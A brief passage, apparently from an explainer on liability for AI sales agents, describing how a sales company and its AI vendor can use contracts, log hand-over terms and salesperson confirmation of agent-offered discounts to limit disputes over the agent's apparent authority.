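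Companies can settle part of this by contract. The sales company and the vendor could agree on who pays for which failures and how quickly the vendor must hand over its logs. The sales company could also tell customers that a discount from the agent is binding only after a salesperson confirms it. Customers would then find it harder to claim that the agent appeared to have authority, provided the company doesn't honour unconfirmed discounts when convenient.
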